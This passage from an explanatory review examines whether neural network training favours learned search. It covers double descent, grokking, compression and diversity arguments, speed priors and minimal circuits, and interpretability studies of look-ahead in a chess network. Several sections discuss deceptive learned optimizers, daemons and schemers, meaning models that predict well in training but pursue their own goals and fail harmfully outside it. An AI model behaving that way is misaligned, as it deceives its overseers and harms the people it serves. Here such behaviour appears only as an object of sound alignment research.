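Later work supports the view that the peak is avoidable. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that in certain linear regression models, a well-tuned penalty on the squared weights makes test performance improve steadily with more data or a larger model. In experiments, such a penalty also reduced double descent in neural networks. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) reports that Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz, in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), traced the peak over training time to parts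 of the network that learn at different speeds. Adjusting the step sizes of different layers removed it.

These results are evidence against treating double descent as a universal law, but not against the main point about the prior. A tuned penalty is a prior, and it removes the peak by making the preference among solutions strong enough everywhere. Even without a peak, when several solutions fit every label, only the learner's inductive bias determines which one training selects.

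The claim that larger models are simpler has less support. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated λ for small two-layer networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number). Networks of every width they tried eventually generalised, but λ rose in proportion to width, so by this measure the wider networks were more complex. Peleg and Hein's experiments also suggest that some of the benefit of width comes from gradient descent, because their wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess and check. This does not refute Hubinger, who counts the effect of SGD as part of the implicit prior, but it weakens any inference that larger networks favour simpler functions at initialisation.

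### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on test data for a long time, and then improves sharply. Training accuracy is already perfect by then, so the late improvement involves a choice between solutions that fit the training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two circuits, which are internal mechanisms that produce the network's outputs. One memorises the training examples and the other computes a general rule.

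Networks choose an answer by giving each option a score, called a logit. Once the network gets every training answer right, larger logits still reduce the loss by raising the probability of the correct answers, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Grokking then has three ingredients: the network can fit the training data with either a generalising circuit or a memorising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. The network therefore memorises first, and gradient descent then gradually shifts weight to the generalising circuit.

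These ingredients were enough to produce grokking in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two hand-built lookup tables. The test loss never fell when the researchers made the general circuit less efficient, and it fell without delay when both circuits learned equally fast.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a general rule stays the same. Storing the answer to one sum modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so a rule that took 6,800 bits would be shorter than a list of answers to more than 1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues use the size of the weights instead of bits, but they also predict a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

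One test of the theory used one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while networks that used the general rule did not. In both cases, the weight size needed also depended heavily on the random seed.

The theory also predicted an effect that Varma and colleagues call ungrokking and believe nobody had reported before. They took networks that had learned the general rule and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on this threshold. The networks ended up memorising even though they started with the general rule and it still fitted every remaining example, which is good evidence for low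 path dependence in this setting.

Results were less consistent near the critical training set size. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six settled at middling test accuracy, such as 83%. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The main gap in this account is that grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has an effect similar to that of weight decay, which would extend the theory, but they did not test this. They also expect sharp switches to be less common in realistic tasks, where a network combines many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency.

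Davies and colleagues proposed that grokking and double descent are the same process, in which a model first learns patterns that generalise badly, then replaces them with patterns that its inductive bias favours, which generalise better but take longer to learn. They predicted that grokking would also occur as models get larger. In transformers trained on division modulo 97, test loss did fall, rise and fall again as width increased, peaking near the width at which the networks fitted the training data. This supports Hubinger's analogy between larger models and longer training, at least on a task with a single exact rule.

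Cullen and colleagues later described grokking as a move from a region with high λ to one with lower λ. In 100 runs of a network with 1,024 hidden units trained on addition modulo 53, estimated λ peaked and then fell as test accuracy improved, although the estimates used only training data. The usual measure of curvature also peaked and fell, but it rose again after the network had generalised, while λ kept falling, so flatness is an incomplete substitute for λ.

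Their formulas do not establish this order by themselves. For this network, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for a typical general solution. These values are not directly comparable because the formula for memorising treats the first layer as frozen, so the evidence that λ falls comes from the measurements. Cullen and colleagues also warn against treating n in the free-energy formula as training time. The dataset stays fixed during grokking, so the theory can rank the two solutions but cannot predict when gradient descent will move between them.

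### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

In grokking, both solutions fit the training data perfectly. More often, a simple feature predicts the labels fairly well and a complex one predicts them better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network trained on N examples then uses whichever feature gives the smallest total of

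(bits to describe the model) + N × (excess bits per label).

One test of this used images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Colour matched the label in three quarters of the images, and the shape of the digit always did. A model that relies on colour therefore needs about 0.81 extra bits to encode each label, while one that relies on shape needs none. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, it would become the better choice at about 1,230 images. The trained networks did rely on colour when there were few images and on shape when there were many.

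In another experiment, more data made the networks less robust. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape no longer predicted every label. Half the images used one colour scheme and half used the reverse, which made colour useless on its own. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 100 random patterns, and each pattern belonged to one of the two schemes. A network that memorised which scheme each pattern belonged to could use colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data used shape, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which would fail in any setting where the patterns were different.

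Across many versions of these tasks, the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicted, because a network can use two features at once. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the theory considers only models that use separate features.

The close match depends partly on how Marty and colleagues measured description length. They trained the same kind of network on one feature at a time and added up the extra loss from before it learned the feature, so "simple" means quick for this network to learn. This measure avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language, but the prediction requires first training the network on each feature, so it would be hard to make for a feature that nobody has thought of.

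Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data reduces the description length of complex features, because the network has already learned part of what those features require. A pretrained model could then stop relying on a crude shortcut after fewer examples, but for the same reason it could also start relying on a fragile cue sooner. They did not test pretrained models.

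## Arguments about whether the prior favours learned search

The hypotheses in this section are algorithms rather than functions, because the question is whether training favours a network that searches for routes or one that stores them. The best-known argument for search, which Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, is that training tends to favour simple solutions and a search procedure is a short way to write down a complicated policy.

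### The compression argument

One example is a task with a single long, complicated maze, for which the model has to output a path from start to finish. The model could store every turn, or it could store a general method for finding a path through any maze, which stays the same length however complicated the maze is. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might produce a model that can solve every maze, even though the model trained on only one.

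An example with assumed sizes shows when this works. A route past 1,000 junctions, with a choice of left or right at each, takes 1,000 bits to store. Suppose that reading out the route takes 1,000 steps, and that a general maze solver takes 400 bits to store but runs for about a million steps. The table scores both in bits, and the one with the lower score is favoured.

| Score | Stored route | Maze solver |
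|---|---|---|
| length | 1,000 | 400 |
| length + log₂(steps) | 1,010 | 420 |
| length + 0.01 × steps | 1,010 | 10,400 |

If a score of s bits means a prior probability proportional to 2^(−s), length alone makes the solver 2^600 times as probable as the stored route. Adding the logarithm of the running time hardly changes this, because log₂ of the solver's million steps is only about 20. A penalty of 0.01 bits per step instead adds 10,000 bits to the solver's score, which makes the stored route more probable. The two are equally probable at a penalty of about 0.0006 bits per step.

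Adding mazes can make the prior favour the solver again, because each new maze adds 1,000 bits of stored route but leaves the solver's length unchanged. If the penalty of 0.01 bits applies to the average number of steps per maze, the prior favours the solver once there are eleven mazes, but if it applies to the total number of steps over all mazes, the prior favours the stored routes however many mazes there are. So the argument depends on how the prior treats running time as well as on whether it favours short descriptions.

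Even if only length counts, the argument shows that a short general method beats a long list of answers, and that method need not be search. In a maze with no detached walls, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall reaches the exit without comparing any routes. That rule is probably shorter than any search procedure, and it runs quickly. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play, so training need not produce an optimizer. They expect compression to favour search most in games like chess and Go, where one general strategy works across a vast number of positions.

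### The diversity model

Their second argument is about how much work training can do in advance. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of 1,024 plans applies 10 bits. Let P be the total optimisation that training applies, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The trained model itself applies x bits of search in whatever situation it faces, and building a model that can do this uses up f(x) of the training. The rest of the training tunes the model's behaviour directly, and this tuning has to cover all N situations. If training maximises the total optimisation per situation, the amount of search is

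x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no greater than P.

The paper does not specify f. Suppose f(x) = x² and P = 100. The expression in brackets increases until x = N/2, but x cannot exceed 10, because f(x), the optimization needed to build the search, would then exceed P, the total that training provides.

| Situations N | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
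|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search adds half a bit to what tuning alone achieves when there are two situations. When there are a hundred, tuning alone gives one bit per situation and search gives ten. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants with animals that can work out what to do in circumstances their ancestors never met. Evolution had to tune plants' behaviour directly, so plants stayed simple.

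The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The least plausible is that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Real situations share structure, so a rule of thumb tuned on one often helps in others, which makes the effective N much smaller than the number of situations. The paper also acknowledges that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

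The paper also assumes that f does not depend on the environment, on the grounds that search is a general method and looks much the same everywhere. It concedes that this can only be roughly true. Efficient search usually relies on knowledge of the problem, such as which moves are worth considering in chess, and training has to supply that knowledge. Search also needs reasonably accurate predictions of each option's consequences, which the model may not have in a truly new situation.

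The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run the model, although a footnote mentions that limited computing power puts some ceiling on x. Searching by trying every option takes 1,024 evaluations for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40 bits. And the formula treats a bit of tuning as worth the same as a bit of search, which nobody has shown.

In this model, the best x below the ceiling is N/2, which does not depend on P. With ten situations, ten times as much training leaves search at 5 bits while tuning rises from 7.5 bits to 97.5. The model therefore implies that more varied environments favour search, but longer training in the same environment makes search a smaller part of what the system does.

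### Whether training can reach a search procedure

Both arguments compare finished solutions, but gradient descent has to reach a solution through small changes. It can find a search algorithm only if there is a path to it along which performance rises nearly all the way, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. They suspect that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. For example, a model that can generate plans but not compare them may do no better than one that can do neither.

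Suppose that in the diversity model, using any search at all adds a fixed 50 to f(x), so that f(x) = 50 + x² for any x above zero. The best amount of search is then zero up to N = 14 and jumps to about 7 bits at N = 15. A process that moves in small steps may never make that jump, even when search would do better.

But the parts of a search procedure may be useful separately. For example, the paper considers a model that has to predict what people do. Because people often plan, the model may need some machinery for reasoning about plans, which it could then use to make its own plans. This could apply to any model trained on data that people produced, although the paper offers it as a possibility and gives no evidence that it happens.

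Whether training produces an optimizer also depends on the architecture. A table that learns each output independently can never be an optimizer. Architectures that can express a wider range of computations seem more likely to produce one. Recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in as input, are an example. A larger model can contain more algorithms, including searches, while the limited size of any model pushes training to compress what it learns. Memory helps search whatever the model's size, because a model that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation.

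Developers can also build in a search. The best chess and Go programs in 2019 combined a hand-written tree search with learned evaluations of positions. A built-in search reduces the benefit of learning a second one. However, Hubinger and colleagues also describe systems whose built-in search uses a learned objective, and such a system can still pursue the wrong goal.

Evolution produced brains that perform search, but it did so by selecting DNA, which specifies a brain indirectly and in far less detail than the brain contains. This strongly favours compression. Deep learning sets each weight directly and has no such bottleneck, so human brains are weaker evidence about whether neural networks will learn search than they might seem.

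### Running time and minimal circuits

A speed bias is a preference for solutions that need less computation when run. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to work against search, because it favours doing the work once in training over repeating it in every run. They turned this into a conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

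The debate goes back to a question that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed in 2018 in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* By a "daemon" he meant a learned predictor that has its own goals and predicts well only while that serves those goals. He was fairly convinced that Solomonoff's universal prior has this problem, and his intuition was that this is because the prior places no limit on computation. He suspected that selecting purely for efficiency would avoid the problem. If a circuit contains reasoning about whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could omit that reasoning and simply predict well.

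Christiano also explained why this is hard to prove. The natural proof would construct a smaller circuit from a daemon, but the daemon's parts could be too entangled for any efficient procedure to separate, as in deliberately scrambled code. He did not think the question had much practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong bias towards simplicity.

His intuition concerns a daemon's reasoning about whether to cooperate. The 2019 conjecture rules out any search, which is a much stronger claim and looks doubtful. Suppose two players start from a random 256-bit string and take turns adding A or B to the end. After each turn, SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the string with one that nobody knows how to predict without running the function. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten turns. (A similar game came up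 in online discussion of the 2019 paper.) No rule of thumb is likely to help, and a table of answers would need 2^256 entries. The smallest circuit that plays well therefore probably searches through the 1,024 possible endings.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger gave a conditional answer to Christiano's question, arguing that even minimal circuits can be unsafe. He assumed that the smallest circuit that does well on average over some set of tasks learns each task by searching for a good policy, which it then runs. He also assumed that on at least one of these tasks the policy it finds is deceptive, which here means it fails harmfully outside training. He then merged the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random. Doing well on the large task is the same as doing well on average over the set, so the smallest circuit for it is the same one and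 still behaves deceptively on at least one of the original tasks.

This can happen because the fastest search for a policy does not generally find the policy that runs fastest. A quick search tends to return policies that are easy to specify, so the outer preference for speed can turn into an inner preference for simplicity. Hubinger also considered why the circuit would not be a lookup table. With few tasks it probably would be, but a table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If the learning algorithm took 10,000 gates and each stored answer took 50, the algorithm would be smaller than the table for more than 200 tasks.

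Commenters found two weaknesses. One pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows that the questions about a set of tasks and about a single task are equivalent, so the support for the conclusion comes from the assumptions. Another commenter asked why the fastest program would learn a policy at all instead of having the best policy written into it. Hubinger replied that for a task such as finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, it is hard to imagine anything faster than a method like gradient descent. The critic agreed that a plain table would fail there but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat learning. Neither side has proved its case, but Hubinger's assumption seems reasonable for a large enough range of tasks.

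In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger was sceptical of speed biases in general, partly because they can make a model generalise badly. For example, a model might learn to simulate bouncing spheres from data in which most spheres only hit their neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbouring pairs and fails once the spheres mix. He argued that a strong enough penalty on running time or depth selects a lookup table that memorises the training data. A commenter objected that this isn't always true for depth, because looking up one of n entries takes a chain of roughly log n gates, whereas copying one input bit takes a chain of constant length.

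Hubinger still had hopes for a prior that penalises circuit size. A penalty on running time alone cannot define a prior over programs, because infinitely many programs can have the same running time and they cannot all have the same positive probability. Circuit size avoids this problem because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. It also partly measures description length, since a larger circuit takes more bits to write down. Hubinger did not know whether this mixture of speed and simplicity would exclude schemers, but he had no strong reason to think it wouldn't. In a later online debate about schemers, he wrote that he no longer thought a prior over circuits might rule them out.

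His opponent in that debate made the more basic objection that deep learning adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time the developers have already fixed, rather than choosing among circuits of different sizes. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also cautions that it is unclear how directly these notions of speed apply to neural networks. The objection does limit what results about minimal circuits can show, because a faster algorithm usually saves no computation in a standard network, which performs the same number of operations whether or not the algorithm requires them.

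### Search on a fixed budget

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the compression argument on the grounds that a network has a fixed computational budget. The post describes deep learning as adjusting a computation with, say, 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The aim is to find the weights that give the best approximate answer within that budget. Search takes up computation and memory that the network could have used for a better direct policy, and the post argues that gradient descent's preference for short descriptions, if it has one, is too weak to make up for this.

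The post's budget is 5 billion operations per run. If predicting and scoring one plan took 50 million operations, the network could compare 100 plans, which is less than 7 bits of search, and would have no operations left for producing good plans. A network of trained heuristics could use all 5 billion operations to choose its action directly.

The post traces the opposite intuition to how people write programs. Programmers value short code because it is easy to write and check, and computer time is usually cheap. With no limit on computation, the shortest solution is often a form of search. For sorting, it may be bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Nobody would expect gradient descent to find bogosort under a fixed compute budget.

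The post makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. In these, there may be no alternative that takes less computation than search, and a bias towards simplicity could then favour search. The network would still need enough steps to run it. The SHA-256 game has no shortcut, but each application of the function takes 64 rounds and the game has ten turns, so a network with 50 steps cannot compute the endings and would have to guess. The argument also allows for a network that has goals but does not search. A thermostat compares the actual temperature with a target and acts on the difference, and a network might do something similar in a much more elaborate way.

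Some of the disagreement is about the word "search". The post uses it for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses it for general problem-solving, meaning a procedure that takes any of a wide range of problems and returns a plan. He thinks advanced search spends little effort trying options one by one. People solving hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies, and may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which the post's author would not call very search-like.

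A commenter suggested a middle position, in which networks learn many heuristics and use them to search much more efficiently. This seems more plausible than either extreme, since good heuristics reduce the number of candidates a search has to score. It also makes the original question less clear-cut, because a network could do most of its optimisation with heuristics and still compare a few plans at the end, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition sets no minimum number of plans.

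### Smooth functions and short programs

The compression argument also works only if training is biased towards short descriptions. A function can be simple by one measure and complex by another, as the parity function showed, and a comment on *Inductive biases stick around* applied this point to learned optimizers. A random walk, for example, can be smooth but takes a long description. Penalising large weights makes a network's function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. Optimizers and the solutions that gradient descent finds may both be compressible, but they could still be separate groups within a much larger set of compressible functions.

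Maze solving illustrates the objection, because opening one wall can change the shortest route from the first turn onwards. A bias towards smoothness would favour giving similar mazes similar routes, which often works but isn't how a solver finds them. The bias affects only predictions for new mazes, because every model that fits the training data has to reproduce any abrupt changes in route they contain.

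Two results partly counter this argument. Musat's theorem connects the smallest possible weights to program length, so a weight penalty can favour short programs, but the theorem is about an idealised transformer that can loop any number of times. The work on Pythia also linked the volume of a solution to its description length, with the architecture as the description language. Neither result shows that search has a short description in the language set by an ordinary network's architecture.

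The discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* includes a simple case where volume in weight space doesn't favour simple functions. The model is a single N by N matrix of weights. Different matrices compute different functions, so no function occupies more of the weight space than another, and a typical function has no description shorter than the matrix. Simpler functions exist, such as those that discard part of the input, but random weights almost never produce them. Networks with hidden layers do favour simple functions, but the experiments that showed this measured the simplicity of the networks' outputs, not of the algorithms that produced them.

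### Loops in a network without loops

A search procedure is short mainly because it reuses its instructions. The 400-bit maze solver runs for a million steps by repeating the same few instructions. Another comment on *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that each weight in a basic feedforward network acts only once per run, so the network has to store every iteration of a loop separately.

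Suppose that 300 of the solver's 400 bits describe the body of its loop. A network that stores a separate copy of the body for each iteration needs 100 + 3 × 300 = 1,000 bits for three iterations. It is then as long as the stored route and has lost the length advantage that the compression argument relies on, and a fourth copy makes it longer. Three iterations would not get far in a maze with 1,000 junctions.

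An unrolled loop would also be hard to learn, because gradient descent adjusts the weights in each part of the network separately and would have to arrive at the same loop body independently in layer after layer. Even if training did produce one, it would stop after a fixed number of iterations, so it might fail on any maze that needs more steps than the training mazes did. It would not be the general solver of the original example.

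The objection is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because networks can do many steps at once. A convolutional layer can apply the same small set of weights to every square of a maze, so a stack of these layers can mark the squares within one step of the start, then two, then three. This takes one layer for each step of the path, however many squares the maze has. A wide enough network can cover long paths in fewer layers by joining routes end to end, which doubles the distance covered with each round. Ten rounds then cover 1,024 steps, but the network must track every pair of squares. So a feedforward network can run some searches, though not as compactly as a program with a loop.

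Transformers fall in between. They apply the same weights to every token, which is a kind of reuse, but they do so in parallel. A layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but not its own final output for those tokens. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps a single pass can perform.

An unfinished essay by the same commenter, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, develops this into a general argument that gradient descent has difficulty discovering looping optimizers. The commenter abandoned the argument after reading about transformers that seemed to run steps of gradient descent internally, but later decided that those results, which came from simplified one-layer transformers and very particular training problems, did not refute it. The results do show that some optimisation steps are close to what a single transformer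 layer can already compute, which makes these steps easier to discover than the general argument implies.

### Recurrence and written-out reasoning

Recurrent networks avoid the storage problem because they apply the same weights at every time step and pass the results forward, so they need to store a loop body only once. The commenter who raised the smoothness objection was less confident that it applied to recurrent networks, and the one who raised the loop objection called them a full-blown exception. Recurrence lets a network encode a search procedure compactly, but training still has to find that procedure, and each additional iteration still takes time.

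Language models that write out their reasoning have a similar loop, because each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. A model can write a candidate plan, assess it, reject it and write another using the same weights each time, so the weights need only one copy of the procedure. The text serves as the memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search. The number of sequential steps can then grow with the length of the text, rather than depending only on the number of layers.

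This also changes the argument from a fixed budget. Computation per token is still fixed, but a model can write more tokens when a problem needs more work, so comparing plans need not take computation away from the direct policy. Reachability may also be less of an obstacle, because text written by people contains many examples of someone trying an option, finding a problem and trying another. A model trained to predict such text may already have the pieces of a search procedure before any training rewards it for solving problems. A developer who penalises long answers restores a per-step penalty, like the 0.01 bits that reversed the order in the maze example.

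The learned optimizer in the 2019 paper has an internal search and an internal objective, so a model that searches in writing does not quite match it. Written search can satisfy the definition if the system includes both the model and its text. But the objective may then come from a user's request, with the weights supplying only the judgement about which plans look good. A model could search in writing for ways to achieve whatever goal its instructions give it, without having a fixed objective of its own. Good planning in writing is therefore weak evidence that a single pass through the network contains a search, or that the weights encode a goal.

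## What experiments show about learned search in trained networks

A network that plays a game well may be using stored answers or rules of thumb rather than search. To show that it fits the 2019 definition of a learned optimizer, an experiment has to find candidate plans inside it, a score that ranks them, and a causal link from both to the output. Because a network can contain information about a plan without using it, researchers test the causal link by changing the internal plan and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

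In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set similar conditions for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. The agent does not have to represent an objective explicitly, so a network could plan in this sense without meeting the 2019 definition.

Finding search in a network is also weak evidence about inductive bias by itself. If search earns more reward than anything else the network could learn, training will tend to select it whatever the prior. To learn about the prior, researchers need cases where search and non-search solutions score equally well in training, or where training selects the one that scores lower.

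### Task diversity

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which training selects the solution that fits less well. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. A transformer saw a sequence of up to 16 examples, each an input x and a target y = w·x + noise, and had to predict the target for each new input. Training used only M different tasks, but every sequence had fresh examples.

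Two solutions compete here. The memorising solution stores all M tasks and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the squared error of task i on those examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower expected error on the M training tasks. The general solution is ridge regression,

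ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the example inputs, y contains their targets and I is the identity matrix. It stores no tasks, and it is the best predictor when new tasks come from the same bell curve that supplied the training tasks.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by increasing the number of training sequences while keeping the tasks the same. Adding sequences made the network's predictions less like ridge regression just below the threshold but more like it above the threshold, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss there.

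This is good evidence of an inductive bias, since the data alone favoured memorising. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected if penalising weights acts as a prior against storing thousands of tasks. A smaller network, with 4 narrower layers instead of 8, had its threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and adding layers or width raised it. When Raventós and colleagues trained the small network four times as long, its threshold stayed the same, which suggests that the networks did not simply need more time to memorise.

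Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task of predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. They treated each network's predictions as a weighted mix of a memorising predictor M and a general predictor G, with

ln [P(M) / P(G)] = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

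N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the code and data that each predictor needs, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. This is the log-odds form of Bayes' rule again, but the evidence grows more slowly than N.

The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula also predicted the networks' outputs under conditions they had left out of the fit. Across experiments with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, the average R² was 0.97 for regression, the average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

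Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps after which memorising takes over:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the gap in complexity would quadruple this time. Adding tasks widens that gap and can also shrink ΔL, so the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. The threshold may therefore be a very long delay rather than a permanent change. In the urn task, networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues reported for regression. Four times the usual training may have been too short to reveal such a drift, because the predicted delay grows so steeply.

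Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. This counts somewhat against the idea that larger networks favour simpler solutions, although Wurgaft and colleagues widened only one part of each transformer layer. The fit is also limited as evidence about complexity, because they chose β to match the behaviour it explains and, as they acknowledge, compressed size is a crude measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

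Both studies compared outputs rather than tracing how the networks compute them, so neither establishes that the general solution is an optimizer. Ridge regression gives the w that minimises squared error plus σ²‖w‖², so a network could find w by searching for that minimum. It could also calculate w directly from a formula, exactly or approximately, without comparing any candidates. The memorising solution is arguably closer to search, since it scores every stored task against the examples. The results therefore support the diversity model's prediction that varied tasks favour a general method, but not its assumption that this method is search.

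### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt by running gradient descent on them as it processes the prompt. This would update the weights of a small temporary model that exists only in the transformer's activations, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

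A single attention layer can perform one step of this. Take a temporary model that predicts w·x, start it at w = 0, and measure its error on the examples by ½Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². One gradient step of size η gives

w = ηΣᵢyᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for a new input x is

ηΣᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x).

With the examples x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, a step of size 0.2 gives w = 2, which fits both. A linear attention layer also computes the second formula when it adds up the earlier targets, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. The 2022 paper reports strong evidence that trained transformers with linear attention use the construction.

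*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction and borrows the term "mesa-optimization" from the 2019 paper. The hypothesized algorithm only partly fits that paper's definition. Many successive gradient steps would amount to a search for low error, but a single step compares no candidates and could equally be called a similarity-weighted sum. The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, whereas the 2022 paper describes the inner loss as implicit. That loss measures prediction error on the prompt, so it is close to the training objective and involves no goal in the outside world.

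The evidence is much weaker outside small regression problems. According to the 2022 paper, results on linear attention probably explain only part of a complex process. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, finds overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks this way, but very limited investigation of more complex ones. It also calls for better methods of distinguishing mesa-optimization from other forms of in-context learning. Some of the evidence it reviews consists of proofs that a transformer's weights could encode gradient descent. One construction uses two transformer layers to imitate each gradient step on a small network. Such a proof shows that the solution is in the hypothesis space, but not whether training selects it.

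Even for regression, the predictor a network learns depends on its training data. When Raventós and colleagues trained networks on few tasks, the networks matched the memorising predictor, which gradient descent on the prompt's examples would not produce. A language model's training data are far harder to divide into tasks, so it is unclear whether they contain enough tasks to exceed the threshold.

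### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines tree search with a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search, so it chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were less likely to be solvable by rules of thumb alone.

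The researchers looked for information about the third move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Their main method, activation patching, replaces the network's activations at one board square with those from a slightly altered position. Patching the square where the third move would land, at layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. By comparison, the largest effect from any of the 61 squares not directly involved averaged 0.55.

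They also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number in this head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A small classifier trained on the network's activations identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Both papers found that the need for look-ahead or its extent depends on the position.

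A later study suggests that the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move each layer would choose if the later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, but 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead of the forcing one.

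Sandmann and colleagues traced this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they changed the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on countering the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one the network chose. So the network does not simply choose the move that maximises its own evaluation, although a straightforward reading of the 2019 definition would require it to.

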